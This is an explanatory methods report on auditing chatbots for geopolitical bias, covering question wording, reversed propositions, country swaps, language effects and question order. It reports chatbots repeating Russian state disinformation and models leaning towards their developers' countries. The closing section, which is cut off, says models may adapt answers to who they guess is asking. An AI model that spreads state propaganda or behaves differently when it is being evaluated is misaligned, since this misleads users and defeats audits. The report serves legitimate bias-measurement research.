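
*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found that four chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in almost a fifth of their responses. According to the Odessa Journal, the rate was slightly over 10% for neutral questions and roughly 25% for malicious ones. Restricting that audit to neutral questions would therefore cut its overall rate by about two fifths. The same cut would bring NewsGuard's 34% down to around 20%, but this is a rough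 guide at best because the first audit counted citations and NewsGuard's counted how often chatbots repeated claims.

NewsGuard has since reported results for innocent and leading prompts separately from those for malign prompts. In a later audit in English and Mandarin, the best chatbot, ChatGPT, still gave false information in 13% of its responses to innocent and leading prompts.

### What dates and definitions explain

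Greene and Shapiro circulated a first version of their paper in May 2026, more than a year after NewsGuard's audit. Chatbots improved in many respects over that time, which could explain part of the difference. That improvement cannot explain the result of Alyukov and colleagues, who tested chatbots on 22 April 2025, less than seven weeks after NewsGuard published its audit.

In the July 2026 test that NPR ran with NewsGuard, chatbots debunked about three quarters of the false claims, up from 48% in NewsGuard's audit. The rise could have causes other than better chatbots, because NPR asked only two questions per claim, one neutral and one leading, and used no malign prompts. The audits also used different claims and only some of the same chatbots. Newer versions aren't always better, either. In a side test by Alyukov and colleagues, Grok-3 supported disinformation in 10% of its responses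 and the older Grok-2 in none, though Grok-3's figure comes from only seven questions, asked four times each.

The same answers can produce different rates depending on what counts as a hit. Of NewsGuard's 450 responses, 34% repeated the claim, 52% failed to debunk it (counting non-responses), and 12% (56 responses) linked to a false story on the Pravda network.

This makes headline figures hard to compare. According to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*, NewsGuard tested five Chinese models on ten pro-Chinese claims, and the models repeated the claims or failed to correct them 60% of the time. The comparable figure for Western chatbots is 52%, though that audit used different claims. Using the 34% figure for Western chatbots instead makes the Chinese rate look almost twice as high.

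How half-hearted answers are scored also matters. NewsGuard counted a response as misinformation if it repeated the claim "only with a caveat urging caution". NPR counted a response as a debunk only if it opened with a direct and accurate answer, analysed the premise accurately somewhere and reached the right conclusion. It did not count a Meta AI response that presented a fabricated magazine report as real and warned in its sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation. Google objected that many supposed failures gave users helpful context and links, and called the questions "rare".

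Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard did not distinguish false claims that chatbots repeated from those the chatbots flagged as disinformation. NewsGuard's published rules partly address this by counting an answer as a debunk if it classifies the claim as misinformation. The dispute is over answers that repeat a claim but also advise caution.

Counting links requires less judgement than scoring false claims, and the two audits' results for links are much closer. NewsGuard found links to the Pravda network in 12% of responses and Alyukov and colleagues found them in 8%, whereas their rates for false claims were 34% and 5%. This suggests that differences in how the audits phrased questions and scored answers account for much of the gap in false claims. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Copilot alone supplied 28 of the 34 links in Alyukov and colleagues' audit. FDD (2026), a memo from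 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, uses citations for a similar reason, because there is no universal standard for bias but anyone can count sources.

Counting sources, though, doesn't measure how often a chatbot supports false claims. Only four of the 34 responses with Pravda links used them to support a false claim. Gemini never linked to the network, yet it confirmed false claims more often than the other three chatbots. Greene and Shapiro likewise found that a different chatbot did best on each of their measures. Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT rarely aligned with Kremlin positions.

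The evidence is not enough to determine exactly how much each factor contributes to the gap. The small audits are imprecise because they ask few questions, but the number of questions explains very little of why NewsGuard's rates are high. Phrasing and scoring probably explain most of the difference between NewsGuard's results and those of Alyukov and colleagues, and improvement in the models may contribute to the difference from Greene and Shapiro's. An auditor could test this by giving the same current models both NewsGuard's prompts and a random sample of Greene and Shapiro's questions, then scoring every answer under both definitions.

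### Questions that separate models

Another way to choose questions is to try a long list on several models and keep the ones they answer differently. Test designers similarly drop exam questions that every student gets right. A question that all models answer identically doesn't help rank them, so an audit can leave it out and rank the models with fewer questions.

Questions chosen because they separate models can mislead an auditor who also uses them to measure where each model stands. For example, model A might take the American side on all 100 propositions in a list, scoring +1 each time, while model B takes the American side on 70 and the Chinese side on 30, scoring −1 on each of those 30. Over the full list A averages +1 and B averages +0.4, so both lean towards the United States. On the 30 questions that separate them, A still averages +1 but B averages −1. Those 30 questions rank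 the models correctly, but they make B look like a firm supporter of China and widen the gap between the models from 0.6 to 2.

An auditor who knows how the questions were selected can correct the distorted average. Suppose the final set contains all 30 separating questions and a random 10 of the other 70. Each of those 10 represents seven questions on the list, so the auditor counts it seven times. B's average is then (70 − 30) ÷ 100, which is +0.4 again. If the set includes none of the 70, no weighting can recover that average.

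Selecting questions by their pilot results also favors those that separated two models by chance, because one model happened to give an unusual answer. These differences will shrink when the auditor asks again, so the final comparison should use fresh responses, not the ones used to select the questions.

*Propaganda AI* applies the idea to individual answers. Its method, RAVEN, flags cases in which a model answers paraphrases of a question very consistently but disagrees with other models. The researchers tested five families of models on 12 sensitive topics, with 360 prompts per model, and found recurring model-specific divergences on nine of the topics. They offer the method as an early warning, and disagreement is a sensible signal for that purpose, but the method would not detect a lean that all five families shared.

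## Wording each question and its reverse

A small change to a question's wording can change a model's answer. For *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test and changed only the line that introduced each one.

When asked in the prompt's opening line how it "perceives" the propositions, GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis. When told to state its opinion, it scored −3.2 and −4.4. That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, as the test's website placed them in 2020. Across ten such opening lines, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions, and a small Mistral model did on 14, but both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant throughout.

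The overall position moved so far partly because every proposition in a run had the same opening, so the opening's effect could not average out. An auditor can avoid this problem by choosing the opening at random for each question.

### Forcing an answer

Ten of the twelve earlier studies that gave language models the Political Compass Test told them to pick one of its options. When Röttger and colleagues left that instruction out, three of the four GPT models never picked one. In a sample of 100 such answers from all the models, 63% gave arguments for both sides and 6% refused outright. The researchers then tried four increasingly forceful instructions, the last of which warned that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The GPT-4 models ignored nearly all of these instructions, while the Llama 2 models followed the plain ones but stopped following them when the threats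 began. Forcing a choice therefore produces an answer the auditor can score, but the model may not take that position by default.

The models' answers changed again in free text. When the researchers asked for a blog post or opinion piece with a clear stance, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any proposition. Noise alone would have caused some switches in that direction, so the two formats probably differ in how readily they get a model to agree.

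Those models are out of date, but newer ones have the same problem. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on ten issues that included the wars in Gaza and Ukraine. For the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, multiple-choice and free-text answers took the same side in 70.6% of matched cases.

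The same researchers wrote each question twice, once in each side's vocabulary, so that one version referred to "undocumented migrants" and the other to "illegal immigrants". Changing the vocabulary alone made the open-weight models switch sides in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs and 9.8% of free-text pairs. The three closed models together switched in 7.3% and 1.2%. Among them, GPT-6 Luna switched in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs and the other two in less than 1%. Vocabulary had the largest effect on questions about Gaza, where it moved answers by 1.10 points on a five-point scale. Anyone auditing a model's geopolitical stance constantly has to make such choices, for instance between "invasion" and "special military operation".

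Averages over many questions tend to be steadier than single answers. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), paraphrasing the prompt made smaller models change some of their votes on parliamentary motions, but their overall ideological positions remained stable. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 individual issues, varying the prompts with paraphrases, other languages and counterarguments. The stance stayed the same in 118 of the 216 combinations of issue and model. Mistral's stance changed on 19 of the 24 issues.

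### Agreeing, rejecting and picking the first option

Acquiescence is well known in surveys of people, where researchers put the effect at around 10%. Models trained on human text might also show it. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered American survey questions in five ways known to change people's answers. One alteration turned a choice into a question beginning "Wouldn't you agree", and another reversed the order of the options. None of the nine models followed the human pattern on all five. All nine also changed their answers when the questions contained typing errors, which don't affect people's answers.

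*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models for acquiescence using questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause is valid. It compared a neutral choice with "Do you agree that…?" and "Do you disagree that…?" Braun considered "wouldn't you agree" too ambiguous for this test because a "yes" can mean either agreement or disagreement. The English results went against acquiescence, and Braun concludes that the models lean towards the word "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

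Braun's counts seem better explained by a tendency to reject statements. Out of 3,394 English questions, GPT-4o endorsed the statement 2,129 times in the neutral format, 1,417 times when asked whether it agreed and 1,476 times when asked whether it disagreed. The other four models also endorsed the statement less often in both of these formats than in the neutral one. Whatever the explanation, an auditor cannot assume that a model tends to agree, and needs a method that cancels a bias in either direction.

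The order of the options can also matter. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) summarises research in which larger models were generally steadier, but all the models were still sensitive to paraphrase and option order. The usual remedy is to ask each question with the options in both orders. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) did this for choices between political proposals labelled A and B, and matched each answer to its proposal before the analysis.

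Suppose a model has no view on a border dispute but picks the first option 60% of the time. It will pick "send troops" 60% of the time when that option comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. The average over both orders is 50%, which correctly shows no preference.

### Reversing the proposition

The same idea deals with acquiescence. In the 2026 revision of their audit, Guey and colleagues gave every proposition a reverse, made by exchanging the two outcomes it compares. The original on semiconductors is that American restrictions do more to protect national security than to stifle innovation, and the reverse is that they do more to stifle innovation than to protect national security. The design crosses everything with everything else:

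11 models × 7 topics × 2 languages × 2 versions × 64 iterations = 19,712 responses

In each of the 64 iterations, the software randomly chose one of ten openings and one of ten closing instructions. The proposition's wording stayed the same, and the temperature was 0.

On the scale from pro-China to pro-US, agreeing with the original on semiconductors scores +1 and agreeing with its reverse scores −1. On three of the seven topics, agreement with the original favours China, so the signs are the other way round. Scores that have had their signs set in this way are called aligned. Two numbers summarise a pair:

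net bias = (aligned score on the original + aligned score on the reverse) ÷ 2

swing = the difference between the two aligned scores, ignoring its sign, ÷ 2

| Answer to the original, then to the reverse | Aligned scores | Net bias | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree, agree | +1, −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agree, disagree | +1, +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Strongly agree, disagree | +2, +1 | +1.5 | 0.5 |
| Disagree, disagree | −1, +1 | 0 | 1 |

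In the first row, a habit of agreeing cancels out, while in the second, a consistent preference for the American side remains. The method also cancels a preference for the first option in a list of agree-or-disagree options, because "strongly agree" comes first in both versions.

Mistral and Qwen both had a swing of 0.22, but Mistral's net bias was +0.045 and Qwen's was −0.73. Mistral's net bias is not distinguishable from zero. Qwen, DeepSeek, MiniMax and ByteDance's Seed all lean towards China, and their leans remain statistically significant after a correction for testing eleven models. Every model was more pro-Chinese in Mandarin than in English.

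But the matching swings are misleading. Before any signs are set, Mistral's average answer was +1.22, between "agree" and "strongly agree", while Qwen's was −0.54. Swing calculated for each question and then averaged can't be smaller than the size of these averages, so the published 0.22 must come from averaging over topics first. Agreement raises the aligned score on the four American-keyed originals and lowers it on the three Chinese-keyed ones, so averaging over topics cancels most of it. If a model's tendency to agree were 1.22 on all seven topics, the average would show only a seventh of that, or 0.17. The order of averaging doesn't affect net bias, but an auditor who wants to report acquiescence should calculate swing question by question.

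Pairing also affects the precision of the result. Guey and colleagues mainly tested each model on 28 averages, counting originals and reverses separately. For Mistral, their figures imply a 95% interval of about −0.53 to +0.62. Averaging each original with its reverse first leaves 14 values and narrows the interval to about −0.26 to +0.35. The habit of agreeing is the same in both halves of a pair, so averaging them removes it from the error too. Even the narrower interval allows for a mild lean, so "not clearly biased" would describe Mistral better than "neutral".

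### What reversal cannot remove

The last row of the table could describe a model that rejects everything or one with a moderate opinion. Someone who thinks the restrictions protect security and stifle innovation about equally has to disagree with both versions, and the four options offer no midpoint. Qwen may partly fit the second description. On propositions about settled science, such as whether human activity drives recent warming more than natural variability does, it had a net bias of +2 and a swing of 0, so it does not reject every statement. Swing therefore reflects response habits as well as reasonable doubt about both propositions. Guey and colleagues add that it reflects any preference for the order in which a sentence compares two outcomes.

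A more serious limit, which they concede, is that a model may favour certain propositions for reasons unrelated to the two countries, and would do so in both versions. For example, each of the seven originals gives a charitable account of one government's policy, such as that American tariffs safeguard economic security or that the Belt and Road is a genuine development programme. A model that always chose the charitable account would agree with every original and disagree with every reverse. It would score +1 on the four American policies and −1 on the three Chinese ones, for a net bias of +0.14. That average is close to the truth, but the scores by topic would make the model look strongly pro-American on some topics and strongly pro-Chinese on others. An auditor can guard against this by asking about both governments' policies on every issue.

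Reversing a question also does not remove the effects of anything the two versions share. If both call Taiwan a "breakaway province", that phrase's influence on the answers remains in the score. So does the influence of the forced choice, and Guey and colleagues accept that a model's answers to such pairs may differ from what it writes in ordinary conversation.

### Swapping the countries

Abboud and colleagues swap the countries but keep the proposition the same. In one scenario, set in 2028, Russia's armed forces drop a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building to kill one suspected militant, and 106 Ukrainian civilians die. In the other version, Ukraine drops the bomb and the dead are Russian. Everything else stays the same, including the invented name of the town. The model may have to classify the act under international law, rate its severity, defend the aggressor or argue for the target.

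A judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads both answers and scores how unevenly they treat the two countries. It gives 0 to 3 points on each of five dimensions, for a total of 0 to 15: loaded language, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and blame. The judge scores every pair of answers twice, once in each order, and the auditors average the two scores.

Two long answers always differ a little, so the design includes 16 control pairs alongside the 16 pairs of countries in conflict or tension. Eight of the controls are real pairs with no recent conflict, such as France and Germany, and eight are fictional, such as Estrygon and Barataria. A model cannot have learned to favour Estrygon, so uneven treatment of that pair comes from general inconsistency, or at most from the sound of the names.

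All seven models treated the countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the controls. The gap ranged from 0.50 points for Google's Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B, and every 95% interval excluded zero. The raw scores would have been a poor guide to this gap. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had one of the higher scores on real conflicts, at 4.53, but it also scored 3.75 on the controls.

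Part of Qwen3.5-122B's gap arises because a scenario can be more plausible for one country than for the other. In 22.3% of its pairs from real conflicts, the model rejected the premise for only one country, for example by saying that the events had not happened. When the researchers told it to accept the stated facts, its score fell by 1.08. Users still get unequal treatment in such cases, but the cause may be the model's factual knowledge rather than a preference for one side.

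The scores also varied widely between conflicts. The average across models was highest for China and Taiwan (5.33) and for Russia and Ukraine (5.24), and lowest for Ethiopia and Eritrea (2.89). An audit that used only the first two conflicts would have found much more unevenness than one that used only Greece and Turkey (3.13).

These figures measure how uneven the answers are, but not which country they favour. The judge also recorded which country came off better. The United States did better than China in 154 pairs and worse in 48, a clear lean. Answers about China and Taiwan were the most uneven, but China did better in 106 pairs and Taiwan in 96. A high score can therefore occur with little overall lean, perhaps because different models favour different sides.

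### The floor

Because the controls still swap one name for another, Abboud and colleagues also ran a stricter check. They left the countries in place and changed only the opening line, from "Consider the following scenario" to "Please consider the following scenario". The judge then compared each new answer with the old one.

In the scenarios about real conflicts, adding "please" produced an average score of 2.54, and swapping the countries produced 3.78. So about two thirds of the apparent bias appeared without any change to the countries, and the swap itself added 1.24 points, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.62. For the control countries, the average was 2.25 with "please" and 2.82 with the swap.

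Suppose a model rates an atrocity 8 half the time and 9 half the time, whichever country is responsible. If the auditor subtracts one country's rating from the other's, the differences average zero over many pairs. If the auditor records only the size of each difference, the average is 0.5, because half of the pairs differ by a point and there are no negative values to cancel them out. Asking more questions makes the estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to zero.

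The average from the reworded openings is therefore the baseline, and a score at or below it is no evidence of bias. Repeating the identical prompt would set the baseline too low, because the models ran at temperature 0, where a repeat returns nearly the same text, whereas swapping names always changes the prompt.

Each model and each dimension of the score needs its own floor. On these scenarios, the floor was 1.37 for GPT-OSS-120B and 3.34 for Qwen3.5-122B, so a score of 3 would be well above the floor for the first model but below it for the second. When the countries were swapped, differences in depth of argument barely rose, from 0.94 to 1.10, but differences in loaded language roughly doubled, from 0.30 to 0.62.

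Signed scores, such as net bias, have no floor of this kind, but the check is still useful and takes little work. If adding "please" to every prompt moves a model's average by 0.2, a difference of 0.1 between two models is not evidence that their stances differ.

### How many wordings to use

Studies vary a lot in how they reword questions. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, used 30 wordings for each of 89 statements. They paired each of ten openings, one of them blank, with the original statement, a paraphrase and an opposite. Guey and colleagues used 100 combinations of opening and closing but worded each proposition and its reverse only one way.

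The right number depends on the claim. Suppose a model's true averages on different questions have a standard deviation of 0.7, and different wordings of the same question have one of 0.4. With n questions and w wordings of each, and enough repeats to ignore chance,

standard error for a claim about those questions = √(0.4² ÷ (n × w))

standard error for a claim about the whole universe = √((0.7² + 0.4² ÷ w) ÷ n)

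| Plan | Those questions only | Universe of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 questions, 1 wording each | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 7 questions, 4 wordings each | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 7 questions, 10 wordings each | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 28 questions, 1 wording each | 0.08 | 0.15 |

Extra wordings greatly improve an estimate of the model's stance on the seven questions but hardly improve an estimate of its stance on US–China disputes in general. The second and fourth plans both use 28 prompts, but the one with more questions nearly halves the error in the general estimate.

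For a claim about a universe, a sensible default is two phrasings of each proposition, each with its reverse, which makes four prompts per question. One phrasing would be slightly more efficient, but then the auditor could not tell how much the phrasing matters. For a claim about a single issue or a short fixed list, ten phrasings are worth the extra prompts. A pilot with ten phrasings of five or six questions will show whether 0.4 is about right for the models in the audit. It may well be too high for the models that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found almost unaffected by changes of vocabulary.

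### Checking that the wordings ask the same thing

Averaging answers across wordings assumes that the wordings are versions of one question. If they are not, the auditor is averaging answers to different questions and treating the differences between those answers as noise.

Faulborn and colleagues had GPT-4 write paraphrases and opposites of their statements, and one of the researchers checked all 178 by hand. Two failed, one because it kept the original wording and the other because it did not reverse the meaning. Some of the versions that passed are also open to question. One original statement says it is good to have a strong leader who need not bother with parliament and elections. Its opposite says it is "crucial" to have a democratic leader who works with parliament and answers to voters. Someone who thinks a democratic leader is desirable but not crucial could reject both. The questions'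 openings also differ in meaning, since some ask for an opinion on the statement and others ask whether it is true.

Two tests catch most of these problems. The checker asks whether an informed person could reasonably answer a question and its paraphrase differently, and whether someone could consistently agree with both a statement and its reverse. It is harder to word a pair so that no one could consistently reject both, and adding an "about equal" option deals with that better than rewriting does. Two people with different views of the dispute should check the wording separately, because a term that sounds neutral to one side can sound loaded to the other.

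Some terms have no neutral equivalent. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that their paired terms do not mean exactly the same thing, since the labels carry assumptions. In such cases the auditor can use each side's term in half of the wordings and report the results both separately and together.

The auditor can also use the pilot answers to check the paraphrases. If a paraphrase changes one model's answers but not the others', that model is probably sensitive to wording. If it shifts nearly every model's answers in the same direction, the paraphrase has probably changed the question, and a person should reread it. The auditor should make corrections before collecting the main results, because dropping wordings afterwards would make it possible to keep only those that give the expected answer.

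## Controlling for language, question order and context

Translating a question changes it more than paraphrasing does, and can shift a model's answers more. Guey and colleagues scored 11 models on a scale from −2 (pro-China) to +2 (pro-US) and found that they averaged 0.84 points lower in Mandarin than in English. All 11 shifted towards China, by 0.49 to 1.32 points.

Any foreign language might have had this effect, so the researchers also asked their seven questions in Portuguese, which is not the language of either side. The average shift was only −0.12, and three of the models did not move towards China at all. Most of the effect is therefore specific to Mandarin, though a small part may come from asking in a language other than English.

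The Mandarin shift is about as large as the gap between American and Chinese models, which averaged +0.12 and −0.75 over the two languages. If both groups shifted equally, their averages in each language were roughly these, give or take 0.1:

| | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| American models | +0.54 | −0.30 |
| Chinese models | −0.33 | −1.16 |

American models questioned in Mandarin and Chinese models questioned in English score almost the same. A journalist who questions an American model in English and a Chinese one in Mandarin would find a gap of 1.7 points, about half of which would come from the language.

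The published 95% interval for the shift, −1.06 to −0.61, treats the models as the sample, so it applies to other models answering the same seven questions. For a claim about US–China disputes in general, the questions are the sample. Guey and colleagues' breakdown of the variance implies that the shift varied between topics with a standard deviation of about 0.48, which gives an interval of −1.28 to −0.39. So seven questions are enough to show which way Mandarin moves these models on such disputes in general. As in the comparison of two models, seven questions measure a difference between scores more precisely than they measure a single model's lean.

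### Language effects in other audits

In Chupilkin's audit of views on the war in Ukraine, the models leaned pro-Ukrainian in every language tested, but the strength of the lean varied. Chupilkin subtracted average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones, so the most pro-Ukrainian score possible is −100. The score was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin. The score closest to zero was −27, in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic.

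The Sango score doesn't necessarily reflect sympathy with Russia. Models were presumably trained on little Sango text, and poor comprehension may well lead them to give middling ratings, which pull the score towards zero. This doesn't explain the Russian and Mandarin scores, because the models are proficient in both languages.

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, compared the effect of language with that of a model's country of origin. They took 30 issues about the United States and 30 about China from about 13,400 news articles, inserted them into 100 writing requests from IssueBench, and gave the requests to two American and two Chinese models in English and Chinese. They measured the difference between sets of answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. It averaged 0.066 between languages and 0.056 between American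 and Chinese models. Language tended to matter more on issues about China, while the model's origin tended to matter more on issues about the United States.

Not all of the language effect in their data is a lean towards China. The share of GPT-4o-mini's texts that were wholly favourable to the issue rose from 6% in English to 22% in Chinese on issues about China, but it also rose from 10% to 19% on issues about the United States. The model may write more positively in Chinese in general. The issues about the United States also include stronger ties between China and Russia in opposition to the United States, and a text in favour of those ties is hardly pro-American. An auditor measuring a lean has to decide which side each issue favours before averaging.

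State media may be one cause of the language effect. Chupilkin reports that Waight and colleagues, in *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026), found Chinese state-coordinated media in training data and showed that further training on such material can shift a model's answers.

*Model Audit*, on the project's website, tested nine newer models on 828 questions about six countries and their leaders and institutions. Each model answered every question once in English and once in Chinese. Judge models then compared each pair of answers in a single language, using machine translation, and picked the one that reflected better on its subject. All nine models were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions when answering in Chinese.

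DeepSeek V4 Pro had a small language gap, with its Chinese answer winning only 59% of the comparisons about China. Its English answers were already strongly pro-China, and it was the most pro-China model in both languages. A small gap is therefore not evidence of neutrality, so an auditor should report the score in each language as well as the difference.

*Cross-National Audit* extends the comparison to 37 countries, with about 135 questions on each. The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in its language favoured its government and leaders relative to their answers in English. This fits the idea that models learn from what a state allows people to publish, although countries with little press freedom also differ in other ways.

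A test of seven pairs of open-weight models suggests that geopolitical preferences arise after a model's initial training. Each pair consisted of a base model, trained only to continue text, and the chat model its developer made from it by further training. The models chose between countries in paired scenarios, in English, French and Chinese. In six of the seven pairs, the further training moved the choices towards the developer's own country or region. Qwen 2.5's odds of favouring China rose from roughly even to the equivalent of choosing it 95% of the time. The French model Mistral favoured France only when the questions were in French.

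The two findings are compatible. State media in the training data could contribute to a lean that appears only after a developer trains the model to answer questions. Base models may also handle forced choices poorly, and so look neutral whatever their training data contained. Either way, a measured lean applies to one release of a model, so an auditor has to measure it again when the developer retrains the model.

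### When to average over languages

Whether language is a variable to control or part of the finding depends on the claim. An auditor who wants to know what English-speaking users see can ask only in English. If the claim is that a chatbot gives Chinese and American users different answers, the difference between languages is the result, and averaging across languages would hide it.

To make a claim about all of a chatbot's users, an auditor should weight each language by its share of use. In Guey and colleagues' data, the average score was about +0.14 in English and −0.70 in Mandarin. Equal weights give −0.28, a lean towards China, but that average describes only a service used equally in both languages. If nine in ten conversations were in English, the average would be +0.06.

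A difference between languages can also come from the translation. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) used the official translations of the Political Compass Test and warns that versions of a questionnaire in different languages may not be equivalent. Its main comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the language from the effect of the translation.

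Guey and colleagues had each question translated into Mandarin and back into English, and a person resolved any discrepancies. Back-translation catches changes of meaning but can miss changes of tone, because a term that sounds official in Mandarin may come back as an ordinary English word. Researchers can also commission two independent Mandarin versions of each question. If the model's average differs by 0.1 between the two versions, and both averages are about 0.8 below the English one, translation error is unlikely to explain much of the gap between the languages.

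### Carry-over between questions

When an auditor asks several questions in one conversation, the model receives the earlier questions and its own answers along with each new question. Those answers can influence the next one, an effect called carry-over. Carry-over can also happen when one prompt contains a list of questions. Starting a new conversation for each question prevents this, provided the auditor turns off any memory feature that stores information between conversations.

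Survey researchers have known for decades that an earlier question can change how people answer a later one. In 1948, Hyman and Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let in Communist reporters to send news back to their own countries, and 37% said yes. Among people who were first asked whether a Communist country such as Russia should admit American reporters, 73% said yes to admitting Communist reporters.

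Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, attribute such results to a norm of even-handedness, which makes someone who has just claimed a right for one side feel obliged to grant it to the other. They argue that this happens only if people accept the norm, favour one side, and don't think of the norm until the second question brings it to mind. The effect on the reporters question was considerably smaller when other researchers repeated the experiment in 1980.

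The effect of question order can also depend on how people answered the first question. In the later data Smith analysed in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, nearly all the people who would admit Communist reporters wanted Russia to admit American ones, whichever question came first. Among those who would keep the Communists out, 40% wanted Russia to admit Americans when that question came first, but only 22% did after refusing the Communists. These groups had only 40 and 74 people.

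When an auditor asks about two rival countries in the same conversation, the model's first answer may carry over to the second. Suppose the auditor asks whether the United States may restrict chip exports to China, and then whether China may restrict rare earth exports to the United States. A model that approves the first may approve the second to be consistent. The two answers would then cancel on the pro-China to pro-US scale, and the model would look more neutral than it does when it answers each question alone.

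Question order does not always affect answers, however. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, report that many experiments on people found no order effect, even between closely related questions. An order effect between two questions about abortion seemed to disappear when unrelated questions separated them.

### Direct tests on language models

Few researchers have tested question order directly on language models, and none of the three tests described here used a geopolitical audit. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, asked a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, 18 pairs of questions in both orders. Most pairs came from old opinion polls. Of the 36 answers, 17 changed by more than 30 percentage points depending on whether the question came first or second, while 13 changed by less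 than five.

The effects were that large partly because the model was so certain. In 17 of the 18 pairs, it usually gave one option a probability above 99%, so changing the order either did almost nothing or flipped the answer completely. Swapping the A and B labels also made a large difference on some pairs, so an auditor has to vary the labels before attributing a flip to question order.

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) tested 22 open models on 3,600 ordered pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong filled in the model's answer to the first question, as either "yes" or "no", and measured how that changed its answer to the second. In 21 of the models, the probability of a second "yes" changed by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. In the other, the smallest Qwen3 model, it changed by 71 points.

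The direction of the effect also varied between models. A first "yes" made a second "yes" more likely in 93% of pairs for one version of Mistral but in 19% for Llama-3.1-8B. Asking every model the questions in the same order therefore doesn't make a comparison fair, because that order can push two models in opposite directions.

In the third test, Gemini answered a Korean media survey in the role of 1,144 invented respondents, with all the questions in one prompt. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) reports an average error against the real survey of 16.8 points in the fixed order and 14.8 in random order. Random order did not reverse any bias, but it changed some individual items by much more than the average. Question order therefore seems to be less of a problem for a claim based on many questions than for one based on a few.

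### Randomizing the order and estimating its effect

A fresh conversation for each question is the best default, and it adds little expense because the auditor doesn't have to resend earlier questions. Separate conversations matter most when testing a proposition and its reverse. If the first answer is in the context, the model may make its second answer consistent with it, which would hide any tendency to agree with whatever statement it is given.

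Some claims, such as one about users who discuss the news with a chatbot for an hour, require asking the questions in the same conversation. The auditor should then draw a new random order for each conversation. Seven questions have 5,040 possible orders, but a well-chosen set of 14 can put each question in every position twice and directly after every other question twice.

To estimate the effect on one question, the auditor compares its average when it comes second with its average when it comes first:

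order effect on B = average score on B after A − average score on B when asked first

Kang illustrates the calculation with a 1997 Gallup poll. When pollsters asked about Bill Clinton first, 50% of respondents called him honest, and 60% then said the same of Al Gore. When they asked about Gore first, 68% called him honest, and 57% then said the same of Clinton. The order effect, meaning the change when a man was asked about second instead of first, was +7 points for Clinton and −8 for Gore. Gore's lead was 18 points when each man came first and 3 points when each came second.

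The auditor can measure the effect of question order on a model by running many conversations in each order. If single scores have a standard deviation of 1, then with 100 conversations in each order, the difference between the two average scores has a standard error of √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.14. Only effects larger than about 0.28, or two standard errors, could be distinguished from chance. With 400 conversations in each order, that threshold falls to about 0.14.

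Some models reveal the probability of each possible answer, which allows a shortcut that Kang used. The auditor fixes the first answer as "yes", reads the probability of a second "yes", and then does the same with the first answer fixed as "no":

P(yes to B after A) = P(yes to A) × P(yes to B given yes to A) + P(no to A) × P(yes to B given no to A)

For instance, a model might approve the American chip restrictions with probability 0.9. When asked next about the Chinese rare-earth restrictions, it might approve them with probability 0.7 if it approved the American ones and 0.2 if it did not. Its overall probability of approving the Chinese restrictions is then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65. If it approves them with probability 0.5 when asked about them alone, the order effect is +15 percentage points.

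Carry-over also affects the margin of error. If early answers pull later ones towards them, answers within a conversation will score more alike than they would if each question were asked separately. This understates the spread between questions, and therefore the standard error when generalizing to questions that weren't asked. An auditor who asks several questions in one conversation should also ask at least some of them in new conversations to check for this.

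### Adapting to the auditor

Even a single question in a fresh conversation has a context, because the model can guess who is asking. In April 2026, researchers tested the effect of such guesses on six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. They used 1,643 questions, consisting of the Political Compass Test, a Pew quiz that sorts Americans into political types, and 1,556 items from Pew's opinion surveys. Each model answered every question once with no introduction. It then answered 587 of them under six conditions, five of which described the person asking:

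6 models × 1,643 questions + 6 models × 587 questions × 6 conditions = 30,990 responses

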